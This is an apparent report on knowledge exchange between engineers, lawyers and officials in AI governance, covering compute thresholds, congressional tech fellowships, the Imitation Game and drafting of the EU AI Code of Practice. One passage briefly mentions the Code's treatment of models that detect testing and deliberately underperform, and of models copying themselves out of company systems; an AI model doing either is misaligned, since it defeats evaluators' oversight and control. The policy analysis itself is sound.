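There is much less movement of this kind in California and New York, where a company privately calculates its total training compute and compares it with a figure in the statute. Star observes, in a passage quoted in a blog post by Moore, that administrators and regulators often try to standardise a boundary object so that its loose and precise versions become the same. The figure of 10²⁶ looks like the result of such an effort, so training compute is better called the boundary object, and the legal threshold a standard made from it.

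Charlotte Lee raised a different objection after spending a year with designers of a travelling museum exhibition, who came from several professions and had no settled procedures for working together. In *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, Lee (2007) argues that boundary objects depend on already established standards, and that researchers were using the term for anything that passes between groups. She calls artefacts that help people push against boundaries or upset existing procedures "boundary negotiating artefacts".

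Much of the history of compute thresholds fits Lee's description. Raising the EU's lower threshold tenfold moved some research models out of scope, and New York's change from spending to revenue did the same for some companies. People in such arguments disagree about where the boundary should be, so they are not using the number to work across it. Once they settle on a threshold, engineers and officials can apply it to successive training runs, and the number becomes a boundary object. It becomes a negotiating artefact again whenever somebody reopens the law. Lee allows for this by placing the two kinds of artefact on a continuum from routine to unfamiliar work.

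Lee also points out that Star and Griesemer knew more about the museum's managers than about its amateurs, because the managers kept the records. The evidence about compute thresholds has the same bias, because statutes and guidelines show how officials use the thresholds, while engineers' calculations mostly stay inside companies.

Since the guidelines of July 2025, the European collaboration has probably been a boundary-object zone under pressure (perhaps a 65% chance). The law compels companies to take part, but both sides know what the estimate is for and remain distinct. If companies simply send in a figure and the Commission files it without questions, the relation is an enforced zone instead. In the two American states, there has so far been too little exchange to call the relation a trading zone.

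### A lasting number and a weaker exchange

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, used the same figure, and lawmakers later put it into SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

But a number can stay in use without any exchange between the people who use it, as the trawl panel's name did. The collaboration lasts only if engineers' knowledge can still change the rule. In this respect, California's SB 53 is a step back from SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have had a state body set the compute figure itself starting in 2027. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology only makes annual recommendations, and the legislature decides whether to act on them.

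The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when technical progress makes it necessary. According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported that by April it still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

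Delay has some advantages, since companies plan training runs months ahead and want to know which rules will apply. A Commission that has just gained the power to fine them may also hesitate to change the rule right away. The threshold has perhaps a 60% chance of still being 10²⁵ at the end of 2027. If it is, the Commission will have to rely more and more on its power to designate individual models, which requires its staff to judge what a model can do.

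In the United States, Congress could end the arrangement even if engineers and state officials understood each other well, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

California's first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department must take advice from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well but is harder to verify, because outsiders seldom know how much text a company used or how fully it used its chips. If the department recommends counting distillation, or adding a test of ability for models below the threshold, it will have passed engineers' knowledge on to the legislature. It could also have good reasons to recommend keeping 10²⁶, but it would need to address models that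 became capable without crossing that threshold.

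## Policy fellowships that place technical people in government

Two American nonprofits, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress, try to bring technical knowledge into government by paying engineers, scientists and other specialists to work for a year or two with the people who write laws and run agencies. Most then leave, and the offices they worked in may understand AI no better than before.

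### How the two programmes work

TechCongress launched in 2015 and works only with Congress. Its applicants write two essays and a technology policy memo, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Reviewers first read the applications without names, then interview the best candidates twice and check references. New fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works, including committee jurisdictions and oversight letters, and visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies. They then interview with members and committees that might host them.

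TechCongress fellows with two to six years' experience stay for about ten months and receive $6,500 a month (*The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*). Senior fellows, who have at least eight years' experience, stay for a year and receive $96,750 (*The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*).

Horizon started in 2022 and places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The next cohort will train part-time and remotely from January to March 2027, so its members can keep their jobs while they learn to write memos and analyse policy. Matching and placement will take place between March and the summer, according to Opportunity Desk (2026), which republished Horizon's call for applications. Fellows in the 2026 cohort receive $113,000 a year, or $75,000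 for juniors, plus $15,000 towards health care (Opportunity Desk, 2025).

Both programmes accept people who aren't engineers. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, past Horizon fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors, and "deep self-study" of a technology can count as expertise. TechCongress used to look for people with science or engineering backgrounds, but Khan (2026), who manages the programme's outreach, writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that it has since welcomed journalists, geneticists and economists.

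The placement figures also come from the programmes themselves. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by the time it began training and placing 35 more in 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Khan counts nearly 140 TechCongress fellows since 2015. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists the offices and subjects of the 15 fellows in the 2026 cohort. Nine of them cover AI, usually alongside other subjects such as energy, privacy or semiconductors, so AI safety is probably a small part of most of these fellows' work.

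### From Google to a Senate committee

Ilona Bodnar's career shows how a fellow's place in the typology can change. A data scientist specialising in machine learning, she had worked at Google, the finance company NerdWallet and a medical AI start-up, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. As a fellow, she worked on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure for the minority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee. The committee then hired her as a technical policy adviser on AI, quantum computing and government technology purchases (TechCongress, 2026).

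While working in industry, Bodnar had contributory expertise in machine learning. It became referred expertise when she used it at the committee, because she had learned it in another community. She was not an ambassador, because no AI company or laboratory had sent her or was waiting for her to report back. Once the committee hired her, she was a member of the congressional staff. By then she presumably had contributory expertise in legislative work too, because fellows do much the same work as other staff.

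A fellow who returns to industry is closer to an ambassador. TechCongress estimates that about a third of its fellows do this, in jobs that involve more policy than their old ones. They can explain to engineers why a committee cares about a particular definition, but they can also help a company lobby that committee more effectively. Lobbying is still exchange, though probably not the kind a foundation meant to fund.

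Some fellows bring less expertise. A lawyer who has read widely about AI but never worked with researchers has neither contributory expertise in the field nor, on Collins's account, interactional expertise, because people learn a field's language by talking with its practitioners. That lawyer may still be very useful to an office that has nobody else, but what they bring is not "referred expertise".

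The fellowships as a whole are best classified as an interactional-expertise zone, with perhaps 70% confidence. Offices can decline to host a fellow, and fellows can choose between offers. The groups stay distinct even when individuals switch sides. TechCongress tells applicants that they "will not be delivering any products", so the deliverables model fits poorly. The main doubt is whether fellows are fluent in both languages, since neither programme seems to publish a test of this.

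### The Imitation Game

Collins and Evans test fluency with the Imitation Game, which they adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group puts written questions to a real member and to someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell from the answers which is which.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes two imitation games that Collins played. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report from the time, gives the same figures.

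Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) point out in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* that Evans also took the test and failed. He knew a lot about the subject but had not spent years among the physicists, so the comparison with Collins gives some support to the idea that immersion matters, though it involves only one person who passed and one who failed. No judge correctly identified Collins, but seven were undecided, which is weaker evidence than if they had mistaken him for a physicist. The organisers had also banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious signs of each writer's style.

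By 2015 Collins was attending about one physics meeting a year and suspected that his knowledge had faded, so he arranged a harder test. Nine people answered eight new questions, and several groups marked the answers without being told who had written them. Each answer earned one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
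|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins nearly as many points as they gave each other, and far more than they gave physicists from the same department who worked on something else. A general scientific education helped little. Similarly, a fellow who was a data scientist at a bank may know little more than a well-read lawyer about how AI companies test for deception.

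The column for the two other social scientists is more worrying for Congress, because they gave every group between 17 and 20 points and put Collins slightly ahead of the real physicists. A congressional office with no technical staff is in much the same position when it interviews fellows. It can tell who explains things clearly, but probably not whose explanations AI researchers would accept. It has to rely on the programme's judgement, which is based partly on references.

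Written answers have also become less informative. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), experts mostly gave ChatGPT 5.1 six to nine marks out of ten for its answers to basic questions about gravitational waves, but gave very low marks to a chatbot that drew on ten fringe papers. An applicant with a good chatbot could therefore do well on a take-home Imitation Game without knowing the subject. Khan says that TechCongress can tell when people use AI to write large parts of their essays, and that overuse keeps the programme from judging them accurately. A live conversation with an AI researcher would be a better test of fluency than another essay.

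### Must an expert sound like one?

Critics have attacked both the idea of interactional expertise and the test for it. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, accept that Collins made a real contribution but think the category puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. That could make the category less useful, because these people know different things and learned them in different ways.

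Their other objection is that Collins misunderstands the body's role in knowledge. Collins cited a woman known as Madeleine, who was severely disabled from birth and whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as completely fluent in speech, as evidence that a person can learn to understand activities through conversation alone. Selinger, writing elsewhere with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, so her understanding did not come purely from talk. A similar question arises for a policy adviser who has never trained a model. Conversation may teach the adviser what engineers worry about, but perhaps not how often experiments fail for mundane reasons.

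Selinger and Mix also questioned what the game measures. They argue, in a passage quoted by Plaisance and Kennedy, that interactional experts are valuable because they give practitioners "new understanding". A conversation would prove this if it made both sides re-examine an assumption.

Plaisance and Kennedy go further, arguing that the Imitation Game favours people who sound like insiders. Their best example is the activists who learned the language of AIDS research and persuaded researchers to change how they ran drug trials, partly by pointing out that a risky treatment may be worth trying when the disease is fatal. The activists might well have failed the game, since they openly criticised the medical establishment and many had no academic training. Collins, by contrast, had a doctorate and a university job, like the physicists. Plaisance and Kennedy would rather ask whether someone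 can "interact interestingly" with a field's practitioners, a phrase from Collins and Evans's own early work.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, reply that they never required anyone to pass the game. Most of their experiments compare groups and reveal little about any one person, and few researchers can spend ten years with the people they study. They agree that skill at mediating between communities is worth investigating but treat it as separate from fluency. They also report that tests with people blind from an early age did not find the bodily limit they expected. They now think their boldest claim, that talk alone can produce full fluency, needs modifying for some conditions present from birth, because these affect early brain development.

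Their main worry is that a looser definition would create "interactional expertise lite". Some parents believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism. They had strong views, vivid experience and a great deal at stake, and could certainly have had interesting conversations with doctors. But they had no way of knowing which papers specialists took seriously, so Collins and Evans deny that they had any expertise on the vaccine's safety. They suggest that anyone who claims interactional expertise should consider four questions:

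- Could the person pass an Imitation Game, real or imagined, and would the likely mistakes undermine the work?
- How long has the person spent in conversation with the field's core specialists?
- Would the definition in use ever exclude anybody?
- Does the person know, without having it explained, which publications in the field are credible?

A fellowship needs people who know what they are talking about, which is Collins and Evans's concern, and whose knowledge does some good, which is their critics' concern. The fishers on the trawl panel were fluent but still lost their influence, and a charming adviser who can't tell a careful evaluation from a marketing document could do real harm.

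The fourth question is probably the most useful for a congressional office, which constantly hears from companies, academics and campaigners who all cite research. It partly addresses a reviewer's complaint in American Scientist that the theory didn't help officials decide which experts to trust. The reviewer also complained that Collins and Evans hadn't said how much interactional expertise is enough, and the four questions still don't specify this.

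### Knowledge that goes out of date

In the second Imitation Game, Collins gave the gravitational-wave physicists four points fewer than their colleagues did. He traced part of the difference to his outdated knowledge. He believed the main reason to build a detector underground was to escape the changing gravitational pull of moving air. That had been right about ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered much more, and Collins marked the physicists down for saying so.

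A short conversation would have corrected that mistake. Collins found it harder to recover his sense of whom to believe. In the first two days after the detectors picked up a promising signal in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from 45 people, of whom he knew only about 20. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could not tell how seriously to take emails from people he didn't know.

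A fellow who stays in government has the same problem, and AI changes much faster than gravitational-wave detectors. The new job may also leave less time to keep up. Dhruv Kathuria, another 2025 fellow, became a legislative assistant to a member of the House, where he covers labour and trade, commerce and manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications and emerging technologies. He could do this job very well and still have little time to talk to AI researchers.

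An office would therefore probably do best with both a former fellow who has learned how Congress works and someone who has recently come from the field. Senator Ron Wyden's office has had something like this mix. It had kept one fellow as permanent staff by 2018, according to an evaluation for TechCongress, and it hosted others in 2021 and 2026. The repeated hosting shows lasting demand for fellows, and it could also mean that the office keeps having to replenish its knowledge.

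Most offices do not keep their fellows. TechCongress says that a third of its fellows stay in government, a third join civil society groups or think tanks, and a third go to industry. On its *About Us* page, however, it says that more than two-thirds stay in "the public sector". Both can be true only if the public sector includes most of those nonprofits, which is a generous definition for judging whether government keeps the fellows' knowledge.

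Thirty-five of more than 130 fellows, about 27%, have become full-time congressional staff. Five of the 14 fellows from 2025 did. Offices get fellows for free, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of the fellows' value. Hiring a fellow is stronger evidence, because the salary comes out of a limited budget that the office could spend on someone else. The 35 seems to count everyone ever hired, so fewer may be working in Congress now.

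Horizon's alumni seem more likely to stay in policy, though its figures also cover think tanks. In 2025 Horizon reported that all of them had gone on to policy jobs or graduate school, and its 2026 announcement puts more than 90% in policy or government. One would expect a slight fall as a young programme's first fellows change jobs over time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an outside charity evaluation, also found that everyone who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers, since people who apply to work in government may have been heading there anyway.

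### Who pays, and what they get

Horizon depends on a few large funders. Tax filings from 2022 to 2024 show $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million (39%), and the top three gave 86%. The other two of these, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, manage charitable accounts for many donors, so the filings don't show which donors the money came from.

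Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, worked closely with Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants to it. In *Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy is funding the salaries of staff across Congress*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying staff in Congress and federal agencies and promoting a focus on AI's long-term risks, and described it as tied to leading AI companies. The worry is that a rich donor with firm views about which dangers matter can place people who share those views with legislators who know too little to notice what their advice leaves out.

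Under Horizon's terms, the host organisation fully supervises and directs each fellow's work. TechCongress says that it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, that no funder provides more than 25% of its budget, and that funders have no say in who the fellows are, how they train or where they work. It also requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest.

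TechCongress also says that it serves both parties equally. Its 2026 placements are close to equal, with eight fellows in Democratic offices, six in Republican offices and one at the House Appropriations Committee with no party listed.

These answers address donors' instructions to fellows better than they address how fellows are selected. A donor does not need to tell fellows what to write if the programme tends to choose people who already share the donor's worries. TechCongress says it avoids candidates with narrow agendas, but concern about long-term risk is common among people who know a lot about AI, and it would be odd to exclude them for it. A programme that recruits from one social circle could favour one set of views without anyone intending it.

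However, host offices can choose candidates whose views they like, and most Horizon fellows receive several offers. An office without a fellow would still get advice about AI, much of it from company lobbyists with a more direct interest in the result. The charge therefore seems a good argument for telling the public who pays each fellow, but a weaker one for ending the fellowships.

The rule against corporate money doesn't cover fortunes that individuals made from technology companies. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman helped provide TechCongress's first funding, according to InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*. Horizon has also given TechCongress $240,000, according to Cause IQ, so some of Good Ventures' money may have reached it indirectly. InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, is more concerned about left-leaning influence. It questions whether TechCongress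 is nonpartisan, citing its early backers, its diversity policies and its leadership by a former Democratic staffer.

TechCongress has survived a change of funders. The Ford Foundation gave it $1.05 million in core support between 2019 and 2021, according to Ford Foundation's *New America Foundation dba New America*. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants of $450,000, made in 2023 and 2026. The second lasts 40 months, which works out to $135,000 a year. At the 2027 rates, stipends alone for a cohort the size of 2026's, with six senior and nine early-career fellows, would cost about $1.17 million. Covering them would take eight or nine grants that each provide $135,000 a year. That is a lot of fundraising, but it would allow TechCongress to withstand the loss of any one donor.

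Horizon has grown quickly and has apparently not had to replace a funder as large as Good Ventures. If it lost a funder of that size, it could probably continue with smaller cohorts. The loss would harm the exchange more than the organisation, because offices that had come to rely on a new fellow every year or two would have to pay for one themselves or go without.

### Jobs are easier to count than laws

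Most of the evidence on careers comes from the programmes, but it is reasonably good because job titles are public and a false claim about where someone works would be easy to expose. The evidence on policy is much weaker.

According to TechCongress' *Our Impact*, its fellows helped organise the Senate hearing at which Sam Altman of OpenAI testified. TechCongress (2025) adds that fellows contributed to the National Secure Data Service Act, which became law as part of a larger act on semiconductors and science. They also supported an unsuccessful 2023 bill by Senator John Thune that would have required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems and certify the safety of riskier ones.

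Words such as "helping" and "supporting" could describe writing the central clause or booking the room. The Altman hearing would almost certainly have happened without a fellow, since senators were eager to discuss ChatGPT that spring. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get legislation passed during a fellowship. It judges success more by what fellows learn and whether they find out what they want to do next. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a career, but it doesn't address what Congress learns from the fellows.

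The clearest lasting results are two pieces of software. TechCongress says its fellows created a system for submitting bills electronically and Quill, a tool for digital signatures that is now fully operational in the House. Congressional staff can use both without help from the people who built them. Neither has much to do with AI policy, where fellows usually contribute judgements about the wording of a bill, and these can't be identified in the final text.

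The programmes could produce better evidence from their own records. Because most Horizon fellows receive more than one offer, some offices must have made offers that fellows turned down. A researcher could compare the AI bills, amendments and hearing questions of those offices with those of the offices whose offers were accepted. The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows probably choose the more active offices. It would be more convincing if the difference appeared only after the fellow arrived and lasted at least a year after the fellow left.

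## Engineers and lawyers drafting the EU Code of Practice

In 2024 the European Commission asked 13 outside experts to draft its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. American fellowships, by contrast, place technical people inside government and leave them to find the right words once they arrive. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, after comments from more than a thousand people. Its safety and security chapter explains how companies with the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

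The drafters' work ended that day, so companies and officials have since had to use the Code's vocabulary without the people who chose it. If that vocabulary is still spreading and developing, it could be the start of an interlanguage.

### Nine authors and a thousand commenters

Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. They came from AI companies, industry bodies, universities and civil society. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had set up four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies.

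The leaders of the last three groups wrote the safety chapter. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in medicine, chaired the group on risk assessment. Each chair had two vice-chairs, so the chapter had nine authors.

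The two law professors among the 13 experts, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, worked on transparency and copyright, not on the safety chapter. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the safety chapter's drafters relied on the AI Office for legal advice. So the engineers and policy researchers who wrote that chapter were mostly trading with lawyers who worked for the Commission or for the companies.

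Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, published on 14 November 2024, and sent 354 written responses. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the chairs also took questions and ran polls in working-group meetings, and met AI companies in separate workshops. The second draft appeared on 19 December, three weeks after comments closed, so the chairs had to get through about 17 responses a day. They warned readers that some passages might be unchanged only because the chairs had not reached them yet.

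A third draft followed in March 2025, and the final text came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The AI Office counted more than 1,400 participants, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses in a closing message reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Very few participants can have learned another profession's language, since most read a document and sent comments on it. The deeper exchange probably took place among the chairs, vice-chairs and a few officials, who saw everybody's objections.

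### What the Act left open

The AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't specify how to do this or how much risk is too much, but the Code provides a method.

Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can demonstrate compliance in another way. However, Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that regulators may look more closely at non-signatories. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of meeting the Act's obligations.

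The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the Code may not create new obligations or extend existing ones. The drafters therefore added a line headed "Legal text" under their commitments, listing the articles of the Act behind each one. Where the Act defines a term, its definition overrides any other reading. Companies wanted enough detail to know what to do, but they could object to any added detail as a new obligation.

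OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

The rule about when a company may go ahead with a risky model changed in every version.

| Version | Level of risk to stay below | How the company measures it | What it does if the risk is too high |
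|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Intolerable" | Tiers of severity | Adds safeguards, or presents a cost-benefit analysis |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "Unacceptable" | Risk tiers, on a scale shared by all companies where possible | Adds safeguards and assesses the risk again |
| Final text, July 2025 | Whatever the company has justified as "acceptable" | Its own measurable tiers, plus a safety margin | Withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again |

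"Severity" was the first term to be dropped. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs asked readers whether the word might cause confusion, since risk combines severity with probability. The Act also defines risk this way, so a company could have put an extremely unlikely disaster in the top severity tier and still not known how much risk it posed under the Act. The second draft refers to "risk tiers", which companies could define by a model's capabilities, expected harm, or both.

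The second draft also dropped the cost-benefit analysis and only encourages companies to consider benefits. Under the first draft, a company could have continued with a model that failed its own conditions by arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks. The chairs explained many of their changes but not this one. A likely reason is that the Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks and makes no exception for useful models.

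The first draft required any safety report sent to the AI Office to be the same one the company had used to make its decision. A lawyer might well want this rule because it stops a company from writing a more flattering report for the regulator than for itself. Respondents who knew how companies work objected that it could lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff researched a risk at all. The chairs dropped the requirement and instead asked companies to give the reasoning behind their decision. This is clear evidence of exchange, because an outside comment about how researchers behave changed a legal text.

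The second draft also contained numerical targets. For the highest risks, for example, a company was to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's full abilities as on its largest non-safety project. LexisNexis (2025) reports that the third draft removed these targets to give companies more flexibility. That draft also introduced "risk acceptance criteria", which Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* welcomed for making release decisions more transparent, though Hugging Face was less happy with other parts of the draft.

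Suppose a company applying the final rule fears that its model could help novices grow a dangerous virus. It sets a tier at 30 out of 100 novices completing a harmless stand-in task with the model's help. In the test, 24 succeed. The company adds a margin of 10 because its testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. The total of 34 is above the tier, so the company must either show that the safeguards it planned for that tier make the risk acceptable or hold the model back.

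The company chose both figures, the 30 and the ten. The AI Office can question its reasons, but the Code doesn't give the right figures. The shared scale in the second draft would have made companies easier to compare, but nobody had yet agreed on one. In the first draft, the chairs had asked whether a standard or consensus on tiers was forming, and the final text suggests that none was.

### Words that belonged to neither side

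Much of the Code's vocabulary comes from either law or AI development. "Placing on the market" is a legal phrase, and "scaffolding", the software that engineers build around a model to help it act, is a term from AI development. Some other terms were not standard in either field.

| Term in the final text | Meaning | Where it seems to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk acceptance determination | A company's decision on whether a model's risks are low enough to proceed | The Act's "systemic risk", joined to a phrase from risk management |
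| Systemic risk tier | A level of risk, usually marked by what a model can do | The Act's term again, joined to the thresholds in companies' own safety policies |
| Safe reference model | A model already assessed, or on the market before the Code, with no known reason for concern | Apparently new |
| Similarly safe or safer model | A model that adds no material risk beyond a safe reference model | Apparently new |
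| Safety and Security Model Report | The file a company sends to the AI Office before release | A cross between companies' system cards and the Act's technical documentation |

Galison thought that a vocabulary list becomes a language only when it has rules for combining its terms. The Code has some rules of this kind, and a newcomer can follow them without having met the people who wrote them. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk, its developer can skip outside evaluation of that risk. If the reference model then loses its status, perhaps because somebody discovers a new danger, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

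At least one organisation, METR, did so quickly. It had published a template for companies' safety frameworks based on the third draft, with a heading for "known unacceptable risks". By 13 August 2025, five weeks after the final Code, METR had replaced it with a new template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), with sections on "risk acceptance determination" and "similarly safe or safer models". METR did not draft the Code, though its staff may well have sent comments.

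The companies were slower to change their language. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* compared their published policies with the Code's measures. Anthropic's was called a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's a Risk Management Framework. Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions dated from the spring, before the Code was finished. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker had to explain to the audience that the Code's frameworks were what companies called by these other names and that its model reports were "basically system cards". In 2026 Anthropic was still publishing system cards and risk reports.

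Companies might be using the Code's terms in private. They must give the AI Office their full frameworks within five business days of approving them, but need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. The officials who read the frameworks presumably reply in the same terms. But an interlanguage should also appear where the law doesn't require it, such as in engineers' own papers or university courses, and there is little sign of that. The Code's vocabulary is better described as a jargon with a few rules, though there is perhaps a 15% chance that it is the beginning of an interlanguage.

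### Did legal language absorb the technical one?

A sceptic could argue that the engineers' and lawyers' languages never mixed much, because the lawyers' took over. The AI Act is a product safety law, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out, and it regulates models in much the same terms as other products. The final glossary defines "including" so that a list of examples becomes a minimum requirement. Without the glossary, an engineer might read the same list as suggestions.

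The strongest evidence for this view is that the final text changed who decides what counts as good work. In the second draft, an evaluation was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best available. Two models were similar if most of those researchers would expect them to have a very similar risk profile. The final text defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, without mentioning who judges it. It defines "best practice" as what the companies with such models accept, and it identifies similar models through a procedure based on test scores and known differences. This is easier for an official to check than the views of most researchers, whom nobody had counted, but it took a formal role away from the technical community.

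However, much technical knowledge survived in the Code. The glossary's definition of deception covers a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Its list of insider threats includes AI models that might copy themselves out of a company's computers. The Code also calls for evaluators to get versions of a model with the fewest safeguards. Lawyers could not have written these passages without learning something about how models fail.

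AI researchers often call the study of how harm could happen "threat modelling". The Code's drafters chose "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

This somewhat resembles Galison's suggestion that in wartime radar work the stronger group supplied the terms and the weaker group supplied the ways of working. The terms "systemic risk", "provider" and "serious incident" came from the Act, while engineers supplied the tiers, safety margins and testing methods. The chapter therefore tends toward the subversive type in its vocabulary, but much less so in its procedures.

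### Researchers who seldom work together

The Code's drafters had a deadline and a text that they all had to agree on. Without these, people who study the dangers of AI often stay within their own disciplines. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why so few studies in the field collect data from people, for example through experiments or interviews.

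Technical researchers reported working across disciplines significantly less often than those who study governance or the social effects of AI. They also favoured human studies less strongly than the social researchers did. Several interviewees thought that the two camps had similar goals and that the obstacle was finding the right people on the other side. Cost was another obstacle. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 human study after losing a grant.

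Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through a conference meant to bring these disciplines together, so the wider field may be more divided than their sample. They also asked about barriers to research on people, not to collaboration in general. Still, the study suggests that a shared conference does less to bring the disciplines together than a shared task does. One interviewee said the conference's attempts at bridging the disciplines "didn't quite work this year".

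The division between safety and ethics also affected the Code. The first two drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every company must address. The final list has only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination moved to a longer list of risks for companies to consider. This may be because the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a fairly weak model can discriminate between job applicants. Researchers who had spent years documenting such harm could still reasonably feel that the safety side had won.

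The same is true of the kinds of evidence that companies must gather. The Code lists experiments on how much a model helps people as one of several evaluation methods, and community consultations as one of several sources of background information. A company could follow the chapter without using either. But requiring them might have encouraged what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing", in which researchers include people in a study mainly to make it look valid.

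### California's shorter route

California also based a law on expert advice, but the experts did not draft it. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom relied on a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener then expanded his bill SB 53 to require safety frameworks and incident reports, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

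At least one person, Rishi Bommasani, worked on both efforts. He was a vice-chair of the European group on transparency and copyright and a lead writer of the Californian report. But SB 53 refers to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" where the Code has "systemic risk" and "serious incidents", and it has no equivalent of the Code's "similarly safe or safer model". California's legislators could have borrowed from the European drafts but mostly chose their own words, which also counts against a new common language.

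In California, the experts handed over principles and left legislators to decide what to do with them. This was quicker and made it clear who was responsible for the law. The European method gave experts more control over the details but also exposed them to complaints that normally go to politicians.

### Complaints from both sides

Complaints began before the first draft, when three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the chairs' appointment and whether the chairs would have enough international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The Commission then announced a group drawn from institutions around the world, which addressed the concern about expertise better than the one about timing.

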